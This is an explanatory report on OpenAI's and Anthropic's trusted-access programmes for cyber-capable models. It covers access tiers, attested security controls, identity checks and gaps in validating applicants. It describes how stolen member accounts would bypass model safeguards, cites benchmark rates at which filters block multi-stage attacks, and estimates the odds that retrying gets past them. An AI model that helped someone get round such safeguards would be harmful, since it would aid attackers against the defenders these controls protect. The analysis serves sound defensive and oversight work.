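# Checking the security claims of organisations admitted to trusted-access programmes for frontier AI

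## What trusted-access programmes are and why applicants' security matters

In a trusted-access programme, the company that supplies an AI model (the provider) gives approved applicants capabilities or looser safeguards that it withholds from ordinary users. The best-documented programmes are those of OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both began in 2026 and serve cybersecurity work. Each has several access tiers, which differ in what the model will do and what the provider asks of the user.

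Providers withhold cyber capabilities because the work is dual-use, meaning that repairing a software flaw takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a developer preparing to patch a product or from an attacker who has copied a target's code. A model going by the wording alone cannot refuse the attacker without also refusing the developer. OpenAI conceded in the same post that such restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work".

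A provider can withhold a model entirely or release it behind classifiers, which are automated filters that look for risky requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that, for one of its models, OpenAI sent high-risk traffic to an older and less capable model. Anthropic blocks the request instead, and its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models stop most cyber work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* classed exploiting vulnerabilities as a dual use, which a vetted defender could get unblocked, and ransomware development as a prohibited use, which stayed blocked even for approved users.

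### How the programmes developed

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, and that the company described its safeguards as precautionary. The pilot based access on identity and trust, with a separate invitation-only route for teams that needed more permissive models. On 14 April, OpenAI added tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), which announced these changes, argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

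Anthropic started with tighter restrictions. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities and that the company did not plan to release it generally. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that the company feared the model could be used in attacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. When it later expanded Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model. If filters cannot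 reliably separate good requests from bad ones, choosing who can use the model is one of the few ways left to limit misuse.

A footnote to the Glasswing announcement promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals when safeguards on other Claude models would interrupt their legitimate work. The first version had one level of access, for the less cyber-capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's help page for the program covered the applicant's use case, the account approval applied to and the need to retain data, but listed no security controls (specific protective measures, such as a particular kind of login) that applicants had to have. Glasswing was stricter on this point. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) described Glasswing's intended members as protectors of important infrastructure who "meet strict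 security control requirements".

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says the merged scheme has three tiers (Defense, Red Team and Specialized), all with access to Mythos models and each with its own security controls. Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier. They needed no new approval for current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*. The page also says that members of the older verification programme kept their existing access under the same terms, including the security requirements.

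Anthropic chose Glasswing's launch partners one by one, and most were well known. Since the merger, any security team can apply. There is a real case for wider access, because Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, a figure that CNA attributes to a survey of a limited number of partners. But a provider cannot know thousands of applicants as well as it knew a few dozen.

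### Three questions about an applicant

Before granting access, a provider must determine who the applicant is, whether its work is legitimate, and whether its accounts, devices and staff are secure enough to keep unauthorised people from gaining access. Anthropic says it bases its decisions on similar criteria: the organisation's work, Anthropic's ability to verify the organisation's identity, and the organisation's security controls.

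Confirming an applicant's identity and legitimacy reveals little about its security. A testing firm can be who it claims to be, with honest clients and written permission for every test, and still employ someone who types a password into a fake login page. The attacker then has the firm's access without ever having applied. This report focuses mainly on applicants' security and covers identity and legitimacy where they are relevant to it.

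Contract terms do not restrain someone who steals a customer's access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids customers from sharing or selling their access, or using it on systems they have no authority to test. These rules bind only the customer, who can lose access for breaking them.

Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 gives a rough idea of how much a thief would gain from a stolen trusted-access account. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that the company ran the model on CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.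 Ten challenges is a small set and Anthropic ran the test itself, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Still, the rise from none to about two-thirds is large, and it is roughly the difference between an ordinary account and a stolen Red Team one.

The risk also depends on the form of access. Anthropic said in its August post that the riskiest behaviour occurs where a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it. An intruder can do much less with a product that runs the model in the background and returns only a suggested patch, but members of a trusted-access programme mostly get direct access.

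As a second line of defence, a provider can monitor how customers use the model, and Anthropic requires data retention for this reason. Some organisations, however, have an exemption that lets them use the programme with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store prompts and outputs. This leaves the provider with little to review later, so more depends on the customer's own controls. Even with full records, an intruder using a penetration tester's account for an attack may look much like a penetration tester at work.

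### The controls in plain words

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires something besides a password to log in, often a code from a phone. This stops an attacker who has only the password, but not one who builds a convincing copy of the login page, waits for the victim to enter both password and code, and passes them to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant authentication prevents this attack. The user logs in with a passkey or a small hardware key that performs a cryptographic exchange tied to the genuine site's address, so a fake site receives nothing it can reuse. An applicant that says "we have MFA" may mean either kind, and the two provide rather different levels of protection.

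Programs usually identify themselves with an API key, a long string of characters sent with each request. (An API is the interface through which one program uses another.) Whoever holds the key can use the account. Keys end up in shared code, in log files and on old laptops, and a key with no expiry date keeps working until somebody cancels it. Expiry limits the damage from a single leak. If a key lasts seven days and a thief copies it at a random moment, it will work for another three and a half days on average. Expiry helps much less against an intruder who is still in the network when the key is replaced and can copy the new one.

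Workload identity federation removes the need for a stored key. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes the steps. A program already has an identity in the system where it runs, such as a role in a company's Amazon cloud account. An administrator writes a rule that links this identity to a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. When the program needs the model, it presents a signed token from its home system. Anthropic's platform verifies the token, checks its contents against the rule, and issues a short-lived credential with only that service account's permissions. It also records the exchange in an audit log. Access still depends on the home system's security, because an intruder who controls the program there can presumably request credentials as the program does.

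Single sign-on lets staff use one company login for many services. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, notes that a company's Claude accounts can then inherit multi-factor login from its identity provider, the system that holds its staff accounts. It adds that removing someone from that system ends their access to Claude on the web, the desktop and the command line. Single sign-on does not control API keys, so a tester who leaves with a copied key may still have access after the company closes their login.

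Managed devices are computers that the company administers through central software, which can require disk encryption and updates, run malware protection, and lock or wipe a lost machine. Login controls protect less without managed devices, because malware on a laptop can take over a session after the user has logged in.

Outbound network controls restrict where a machine can send data. An allowlist permits only named destinations, while a denylist blocks only named destinations and so misses any harmful address that nobody has listed. OpenAI lets users of its coding agent set either kind for each project, and warns that internet access brings risks such as leaked credentials and prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains hostile instructions. An applicant with a short denylist could truthfully say that it has outbound controls.

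### One applicant, from application to first use

Larkfield Testing is an invented company with 40 staff, 12 of whom break into computer systems for paying clients. It wants Red Team Access in Anthropic's programme, and its administrator applies through the provider's online portal. The steps below follow Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the later version of the help page.

Larkfield gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its work, and supplies proof of its standing, such as an accreditation from CREST, a body that accredits testing firms. It also submits a self-attestation, a formal statement that it has the required controls: phishing-resistant login, API keys replaced at least every seven days, accounts on the company's own domain, devices under its control, outbound network controls, and background checks on staff. Suppose the statement is true except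 that three of the twelve testers work on their own laptops, and the administrator who filled in the form does not know this.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has lengthened the longer reviews. An applicant that qualifies for the lower tier gets it while the review continues, so Larkfield might have Defense Access on day 2 and approval for Red Team Access on day 20. Enrolment is the point at which a provider has approved an organisation and its access can be turned on. Larkfield would reach that point twice, once for each tier.

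After approval, the administrator still has to create a workspace (a separate compartment in Anthropic's Console for developers), add the twelve testers and turn on the programme. The Console checks some settings itself at this stage. For Red Team Access, it keeps the workspace inactive until API keys are turned off altogether, which is stricter than the seven-day replacement in the attestation. This is a provider-enforced control, meaning that access does not work unless the customer meets the requirement.

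On day 21 a tester using a personal laptop points the model at Larkfield's own client portal. (Work on a client's systems needs a separate approval.)

Validating a claimed control means confirming it with evidence beyond the applicant's word. By day 21, Larkfield's API key setting has been validated, because the Console would not have activated the workspace without it. Its control of its devices, outbound network rules and background checks have not been validated. The validation gap is the difference between the access already granted and the access whose security conditions someone has validated. Larkfield has full Red Team Access, but nobody has validated all the conditions for it.

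The gap consists of what nobody has confirmed, whether or not it is true, so it would be just as wide if all twelve testers used company laptops. It can also widen without a new application. If Larkfield hires a thirteenth tester in the spring, the administrator can add that person to the workspace, provided the new tester belongs to the team named in the application and meets the tier's security requirements. Larkfield's original statement would then have to be true of an employee and a computer that the firm did not have when it made the statement.

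### What "self-assessed" means

Anthropic decided which tier Larkfield received. Under the October version of Anthropic's help page, applicants filled out one application and Anthropic placed them at the highest tier their information supported. Under the later version, applicants name the tier they want and Anthropic may grant a lower one.

If nobody tests a control, Anthropic has only the applicant's own assessment of it to rely on, and any errors in that assessment carry over into Anthropic's placement decision. A self-assessed security tier is therefore one whose requirements the applicant itself says it meets, whether or not the provider makes the final placement.

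Published accounts differ on how far this applies. Help Net Security wrote that applicants must "provide proof of the security controls" for their tier, whereas Anthropic tells them to make sure they "can attest" to having them. Anthropic's own wording is the better guide to its process. Anthropic does ask for documents, but for a firm like Larkfield these concern the firm's standing as a tester. An in-house red team (a company's own staff who simulate attacks) must also show evidence of a security programme. Either an independent audit report or a paid bug bounty programme (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for a year is enough, but the bounty programme would not show whose laptops the team uses.

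Reviewers may well do more than the help page describes. Anthropic says it may ask for more information, and that it reviews every application for the Specialized tier in depth with the US government. OpenAI reviews requests before it enables access and may ask for "verification or trust information", which could cover a signed statement or an auditor's report. A tier's name doesn't show which claims anyone checked, so someone checking a particular enrolment needs to go through that applicant's file control by control.

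## What each access tier allows and what it requires

A reviewer of Larkfield's file needs to know what Red Team Access requires and how that differs from the tiers on either side. Anthropic publishes most of this information. Some details changed after October, so the table follows the later version of Anthropic's help page.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
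| **Permitted work** | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building ways to detect attacks, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, building offensive tools and exploits | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
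| **Approved users** | No default limit; an individual's access covers that person alone | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Login (attested)** | Any MFA; phishing-resistant MFA from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant MFA | Phishing-resistant MFA, single sign-on |
| **API keys (attested)** | Replaced at least every seven days; no static or long-lived keys from 15 December 2026 | Replaced at least every seven days | Replaced at least every seven days |
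| **Accounts and staff (attested)** | None listed | Company-domain accounts, background checks | Company-domain accounts, background checks |
| **Devices and network (attested)** | None listed | Organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls | Organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, managed devices with malware protection |

### The same models behind different filters

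All three tiers include the same models, which on the later help page are Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The tiers differ in how much cyber work the safeguards allow. In April, only Glasswing members could use a Mythos model, but a bug hunter with a paid individual plan can now apply for Defense Access to use one. At this tier Anthropic relies more on its filters than on its choice of customer, which is probably why it asks Defense applicants for only two controls.

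Users can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without joining the programme. Defense Access adds work that the filters would otherwise interrupt, such as reverse-engineering malware or confirming that a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access also allows users to build exploits. Confirming a flaw and exploiting it overlap, because a common way to confirm one is to write a small program that triggers it, and that program can be the beginning of an exploit. The help page gives no rule for separating the two. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still get refusals for some permitted work.

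Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Help Net Security reports that real-time blocks also still stop Red Team users from deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems. The programme loosens only the cyber safeguards, so the ordinary restrictions on biology apply even to Specialized members.

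Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for teams that test systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and the networks banks use to pay each other. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test these systems and describe the work that Red Team Access would block. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access.

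### Work for clients

A tier by itself covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, along with its independent bug bounty research. Larkfield is paid to test other people's systems, so Red Team Access alone covers very little of its work, and it has to apply again for each service it sells.

In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the approved firm's staff operate the model and give the client finished work that they have reviewed. In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts constrained products only for Defense Access and only with data retention on. It does not yet accept products that let clients write their own prompts. Applicants must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. In October Anthropic also had managed-service applicants confirm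 six security commitments, which the help page did not list.

These limits matter for security because every client who could prompt the model would give attackers another way in, through logins and laptops that neither Anthropic nor the approved firm controls. When a company hires outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply. The reviewer then has to look at the testing firm's devices and staff, and the client's security certificate is of little help.

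### Who inside the organisation gets access

Everyone an organisation adds must meet the tier's security requirements. The number of people this covers and the settings Anthropic's systems enforce depend on how the organisation uses Claude.

| Where the organisation uses Claude | Who or what receives the tier | Settings the customer must get right, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max or Ultra plan (Defense only) | The individual subscriber, automatically | None listed |
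| Team plan (Defense only) | Every user, automatically | None listed |
| Enterprise plan | Users with a custom role that includes the programme | The right role |
| Claude Console | Members of the workspaces the administrator chooses | API key rule; seat limit in the upper tiers |
| Claude Platform on AWS or Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry | Accounts the customer has linked | Tier turned on for the linked account |
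| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Projects the customer has linked | Tier turned on; data sharing with Anthropic turned on |

If a company of 60 people on a Team plan is granted Defense Access because three of them do security work, all 60 receive it, since a Team plan cannot split access between users. The company's statement about MFA must then be true of all 60, including people who do no security work, such as an accountant. An Enterprise or Console customer can limit Defense Access to the three people who need it, but does not have to, because the tier has no default limit on users.

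In the upper tiers, the Console counts seats, and every organisation administrator takes one. A company with ten administrators who do no testing has 15 Specialized seats left for its testers. If the company exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access to the programme until it is back within the limit. The cap limits how many people and laptops a reviewer has to check and gives companies a reason to have fewer administrators. However, counting seats does not establish that the people in them belong to the team named in the application.

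The login that needs checking also depends on how the tester reaches the model. A tester who uses an Amazon cloud account signs in to Amazon, so a passkey on their Claude account doesn't protect that access. Members can also use Defense and Red Team Access through third-party coding tools built on Claude, and the same problem arises if those tools have their own logins. A customer can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google projects, and can add another after approval without a new application.

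A company's Claude account and its Console account count as separate organisations, so a company that uses both has to apply separately for each. It can also hold different tiers for different teams, and Anthropic advises keeping each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. A reviewer therefore has to establish which account and tier an attestation covers before testing its claims.

By default, the programme requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not yet support. For now, Anthropic limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations with an exemption that lets them use it with zero data retention. Anthropic plans to add customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a forthcoming arrangement in which eligible organisations store the data in their own cloud infrastructure.

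### What the names of the controls leave open

The help page names the controls but barely defines them. In October, Anthropic referred readers to a separate article, "CVP Security Requirements", for the details. The later version of the page lists the controls itself and does not mention the article.

The wording on devices is the most likely to cause trouble. Red Team applicants attest to "organization-controlled devices", while Specialized applicants attest to those plus "managed devices with malware protection". If the second phrase adds anything, a device can be under an organisation's control without being managed. Suppose Larkfield buys laptops for the three testers who had been using their own, but installs no central software on them. Larkfield owns the laptops and can demand them back, so it could honestly say it controls them. But it could not remotely wipe a stolen one or tell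 whether its disk was encrypted. Two reviewers might both read the wording reasonably and still disagree about whether Larkfield passes.

The term "background checks" is no clearer, because it leaves open whether contractors need them, what a check must cover and how old it can be.

Single sign-on appears only on the Specialized list. A Red Team organisation can apparently meet the login requirement with passkeys on separate Claude accounts. If it does, its administrator has to remember to remove departing testers from Claude as well as from the company's main directory.

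A reviewer may be able to settle some of these points by reading the application. Anthropic lets an organisation download its application and the programme terms as a PDF, which should contain the exact wording the applicant accepted. Applicants cannot edit an application after submitting it, so the PDF also records what they claimed when they applied. The PDF is a better starting point for a reviewer than the public page.

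### API keys: seven days or none

Anthropic's instructions for both upper tiers appear inconsistent, which affected Larkfield's application. Applicants attest to replacing API keys every seven days, but the Console then requires them to turn API keys off altogether. The requirements for Defense Access are consistent. Until 15 December 2026, Defense applicants attest to replacing keys every seven days, and the Console accepts only keys that expire within seven days.

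An applicant can satisfy both rules by turning its keys off. A workspace with no keys has no key older than seven days, so the applicant can truthfully make the attestation. An applicant that replaces its keys every week can also make it, but its workspace will stay inactive.

Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* is consistent with the stricter rule but does not confirm it. It says a programme applies only to API traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements. For users whose requests fail at login, it advises checking the single sign-on session or the federated token (the short-lived credential that workload identity federation provides), and it does not mention API keys.

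Anthropic does not explain why the attestation is weaker than the Console rule. The attestation may cover keys throughout the organisation, while the Console rule covers only the programme's workspaces. Anthropic may also have worded the attestation to fit every route to the model, including cloud accounts, for which the help page describes no automatic check on keys. Or the wording may be out of date. Whichever explanation is right, a reviewer can expect no keys in a Console workspace and ask separately about keys everywhere else the organisation uses its tier. Problems are more likely in those other places because the Console enforces its rule.

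Whether a key still works after a tester leaves depends on its type as well as its age. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes keys that belong to a person or a service account from older workspace keys. The newer type stops working when the organisation removes the key's owner. A workspace key has no such owner, so under a seven-day rule it can keep working for up to a week after the tester leaves.

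### The change on 15 December 2026

From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require Defense members to use phishing-resistant MFA and will bar them from using static or long-lived keys. The Console will not accept any API keys for the tier after that date.

Anthropic offers workload identity federation for programs and a command-line login for people as replacements for keys. Federation covers the whole Claude API and works with any identity provider that supports OpenID Connect, a widely used standard that lets one system confirm a login to another. A researcher working alone may have no identity provider, so the command-line login will probably be the practical choice.

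The change removes the difference in login strength between Defense and Red Team Access, and the Console will treat API keys the same way in every tier. The controls for the two tiers will then differ only in company accounts, device control, outbound network controls and background checks. Anthropic can see an account's domain from its email address. The other three depend on the applicant's equipment and records, and the help page describes no automatic check on any of them, so the controls that justify a higher tier will mostly be the ones Anthropic is least able to see.

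### What a wrong placement would unlock

Anthropic may put an applicant in a tier whose conditions the applicant does not meet, or an intruder may take over a legitimate member's account. The CyScenarioBench results indicate how much capability the wrong user could gain in either case. Opus 5.5 completed four of 50 trials with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) also gives a benchmark score for the model with no safeguards, which represents Specialized Access. It scored 67.6 per cent, against 68 per cent for Red Team Access, so the Red Team safeguards did not lower the model's score on this test. No whole number of successes in 50 trials comes to 67.6 per cent, so that figure probably rests on a different number of runs or another way of scoring.

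On this benchmark, most of the risk of placing an applicant in the wrong tier lies between Defense and Red Team Access, where the success rate rises from 8 to 68 per cent. Placing a Red Team applicant in the Specialized tier makes no measurable difference, but the benchmark is poorly suited to finding one. Red Team Access still blocks tests of high-risk safety systems, yet the safeguards blocked none of the Red Team trials, so the challenges cannot have included much of that work. Specialized Access adds those tests, and a mistake there could do the most harm.

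The Defense result of four successes in 50 trials is less reassuring than it sounds. The safeguards stopped the other 46 trials "at some point", which might mean at the first step or just before the last, and an attacker could still benefit from a half-finished operation. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81 per cent.

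That calculation may well be too pessimistic. All four successes could have come from a single challenge that the filters misjudged, in which case retrying the others would achieve nothing. Anthropic also has a good chance of noticing someone who repeatedly triggers the filters, at least where it retains data. But a stolen Defense account is clearly useful to an attacker, and this tier has the fewest required controls and no default limit on users.

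All these results are for one model. CNA describes Mythos as Anthropic's most cyber-capable family, but in October Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its "most capable cyber model yet". The published results for the tiers exclude the Mythos models and so may not represent the worst case.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's current levels are Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which replaced an earlier set. In security, a blue team defends and a red team attacks, so the names suggest that the levels are divided much like Anthropic's Defense and Red Team tiers.

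Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware passkeys, which are phishing-resistant. It required phishing-resistant MFA earlier than Anthropic, which let individuals in its Defense tier use any kind of MFA until 15 December.

The passkey rule applies to individuals, but a company account can expose many more people and machines than a personal one. OpenAI's description of Trusted Access for Cyber is much less specific about organisations. It provides for a review and requests for information, but does not require an organisation to adopt a particular login method, device policy or key lifetime.

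### What each company has made public

Anthropic has published the controls for each tier, the seat limits, the prohibited activities and the Console's rule on API keys, but has said much less about what would count as meeting a control. The Console's status labels ("Not set", "Not met", "Allowed") suggest that it may check more than API keys. On the help page, Anthropic does not name the other settings or say whether its staff ask for evidence about devices, outbound network controls or background checks before approving a Red Team applicant.

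OpenAI has published its passkey rule for individuals and its ban on sharing or selling access. It also has a general right to ask organisations for information, but outsiders can learn little from this about the security it expects of them. OpenAI may well ask for as much as Anthropic does, in its contracts or during its reviews.

A reviewer can draft a checklist for a member of Anthropic's programme from public documents, then confirm the exact wording against the member's downloaded copy of its application. For an organisation in OpenAI's programme, the reviewer has to start with the organisation's own agreement and its correspondence with OpenAI.

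## Checking who the applicant is and whether its work is authorised

Before Larkfield's security controls matter, Anthropic has to establish that the firm exists, that the person applying is authorised to act for it, and that the firm attacks only systems it has permission to test.

### Confirming a person's identity

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that individuals must show a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, digital IDs or employee badges. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that the process matches the selfie to the document and uses liveness detection to look for signs that a real person is in front of the camera.

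Asking for the physical document makes it harder to use a picture of somebody else's passport, and the selfie makes it harder to use a stolen passport. A pass is good evidence that a living person who resembles the photo held the document on the day of the check. It doesn't show what that person intends, who employs them, or who will use the account later. Anthropic does not say how often the check accepts a forgery.

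Persona stores the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can open the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it shares this data only with its fraud-prevention partners or where the law requires it. An outside assessor should therefore expect to see the result of the check but not the ID itself.

The other published steps for an individual applying for Defense Access are to describe the work, attest to the controls and accept the terms. Help Net Security reports that the tier is open to individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's list for Defense applicants does not include documents proving such a record.

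### Linking the person to the organisation

The person who applies on behalf of an organisation goes through the same ID check. If the organisation's details match the official register, the company exists. But fraudsters register companies too, so a match does not show good faith. Nor does it show that the applicant has any connection to the company, because anyone can copy a company number from a public register.

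The applicant's email address partly links them to the company. Anthropic tells organisations to apply from an account on their own email domain where they have one. This shows that the applicant controls a mailbox at that domain, but a reviewer still has to confirm that the domain belongs to the company and isn't a lookalike with one letter changed. Anthropic also requires the account's owner or administrator to submit the application, but a person who opens a new Anthropic account can presumably become its administrator without holding any position at the company.

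Organisations that reach Claude through a cloud provider must also prove that they administer the cloud account. On Amazon's cloud, the applicant enters a 12-digit account number, creates a "verification role" (a set of permissions for this check) inside the account, and asks Anthropic's portal to verify it. On Google's and Microsoft's clouds, the applicant runs commands that the portal supplies. Someone who only knows the account number cannot complete these steps, so passing is strong evidence that the applicant controlled the account at the time.

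Being able to run commands in a cloud account is not evidence that the company owns it. A fraudster could open an account and link it to an application in Larkfield's name. A reviewer can check for this by asking for a cloud invoice and comparing the name and account number on it with the application. An intruder with a stolen administrator login could also run the same commands as the real administrator. Preventing that depends on how well the company protects its administrators' logins.

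### Evidence that the applicant does offensive work

Defense applicants only describe their work. Red Team applicants must support their description with evidence, which depends on the type of applicant.

| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| **In-house red team** | Proof of a security programme; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one of: staff with offensive security certifications, public evidence of the team's work, or a redacted internal test report |
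| **Testing firm** | One of: a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
| **Smaller testing firm without any of those** | All of: business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive certifications, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
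| **Government red team** | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme |

CVE is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A CVE credit names whoever found a flaw, so it shows that someone at the firm had the skill to find at least one. It doesn't show whether the firm has paying clients or secure laptops. A credit has probably become easier to earn, because models like Claude can now find many vulnerabilities.

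A CVE Numbering Authority can assign catalogue numbers to new flaws, and FIRST is an international association of incident response teams. Being a numbering authority or a member of FIRST shows that other security organisations recognise the firm and deal with it. It doesn't show that the firm does penetration testing, which is a different job from cataloguing flaws or handling incidents. CREST or CHECK accreditation is better evidence because it concerns testing itself, but how much it proves depends on what the accrediting body examined and when.

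Some of these alternatives are much easier to meet than others. A three-person company that registered last month and has one CVE credit matches the row for testing firms, while a ten-year-old firm with no credit must produce four kinds of evidence. Anthropic says that matching a row does not guarantee approval, so its reviewers can correct for this. Someone reviewing the file afterwards should check which item the firm relied on.

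Individual certifications such as OSCP show that a person passed an exam in offensive techniques, but not that the person still works at the firm or will be the one using the model. Requiring a company to have been registered for at least a year keeps out companies formed for the application, but not dormant companies bought for it. Redacted test reports help the reviewer judge whether the team writes like professionals, but redaction usually removes the client's name, so the reviewer can't ask the client whether the test took place. A client reference is better evidence if the reviewer calls the client.

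An in-house team can offer either an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (for a standard on managing information security) or a SOC 2 Type II report (an auditor's account of how controls worked over a period) as independent audit evidence for its security programme. In place of an audit or a bug bounty programme, the team can use the cybersecurity section of the company's latest annual report. Operators of critical infrastructure can also cite a security obligation in their sector, and they must show that they are listed in a sector registry. The company writes its own annual report, and though it has a reason to be careful because investors may sue over false statements, the cybersecurity section is usually general and unlikely to mention the red team's computers. A legal obligation shows only what the operator ought to be doing.

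Anthropic prefers links that it can check without relying on the applicant, such as a public registry, a certification directory or the certificate issuer's page. If no public link exists, it wants the full, dated document. A screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Applicants can edit a screenshot, but they normally can't change a registry that someone else runs. The name on the evidence must also match the applicant's, which makes it harder for a firm to present a sister company's accreditation as its own.

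OpenAI publishes the factors it considers rather than a list of documents. An early version of its Trusted Access help page listed four: identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor concerns the applicant's usefulness more than its trustworthiness, and probably favours applicants whose software many other people depend on. OpenAI also said that buying a contract would not guarantee access to what was then its most permissive model.

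### Permission to test

A skilled tester with real clients can still attack a system without permission. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is mostly a promise about future tests, so no document available at enrolment could prove it.

The list for testing firms does not include this confirmation. These firms need separate approval before serving clients, and in that application Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It does not list the clients' contracts among the things to prepare, so the firm itself has to check whether a client agreed to a particular test.

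A reviewer can check the promise later by picking several past tests and asking for the written permission for each. The permission should predate the test, name the systems attacked, and be signed by someone who controls them. The last requirement can be difficult. Larkfield's client, for instance, could approve an attack on its own website but not on the payment company that handles the website's transactions.

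### Review with the US government

Anthropic does not say which US agency takes part in its joint reviews for Specialized Access, what that agency examines or whether it can veto an applicant. It said in October that it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad, so the tier is not closed to foreign applicants.

Some current members may not have gone through this review, because Glasswing members needed no new approval. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms already had access to Mythos through Glasswing in June. Anyone checking one of these members should ask when it was admitted and what, if anything, was checked at the time.

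The government has a wider role in choosing who gets new models early. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold in classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing models.

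The order gives the purpose of selecting partners, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it sets no criteria for selecting them. It attaches cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements to the government's own access to a model, but none to the partners' access. The agencies may have added requirements for partners in the framework, which the administration has kept private.

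Accounts differ on how much say the government has in practice. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration had started dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly did so through Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate fixes for vulnerabilities. The White House called participation voluntary. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that Gold Eagle carries out a different section of the order and does not change the framework for new models.

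The legal analysis is a better guide to what the executive order provides, but it cannot rule out informal pressure. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government had recently used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. After that, Anthropic may not feel free to refuse a request about its partner list. Anthropic has not said whether its joint review for Specialized Access takes place under the executive order, so a reviewer should not assume that a "trusted partner" and a Specialized member passed the same checks.

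### The dispute over public criteria

The administration finished the framework in early August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear who the trusted partners were or whether foreign governments could be among them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished on 10 September.

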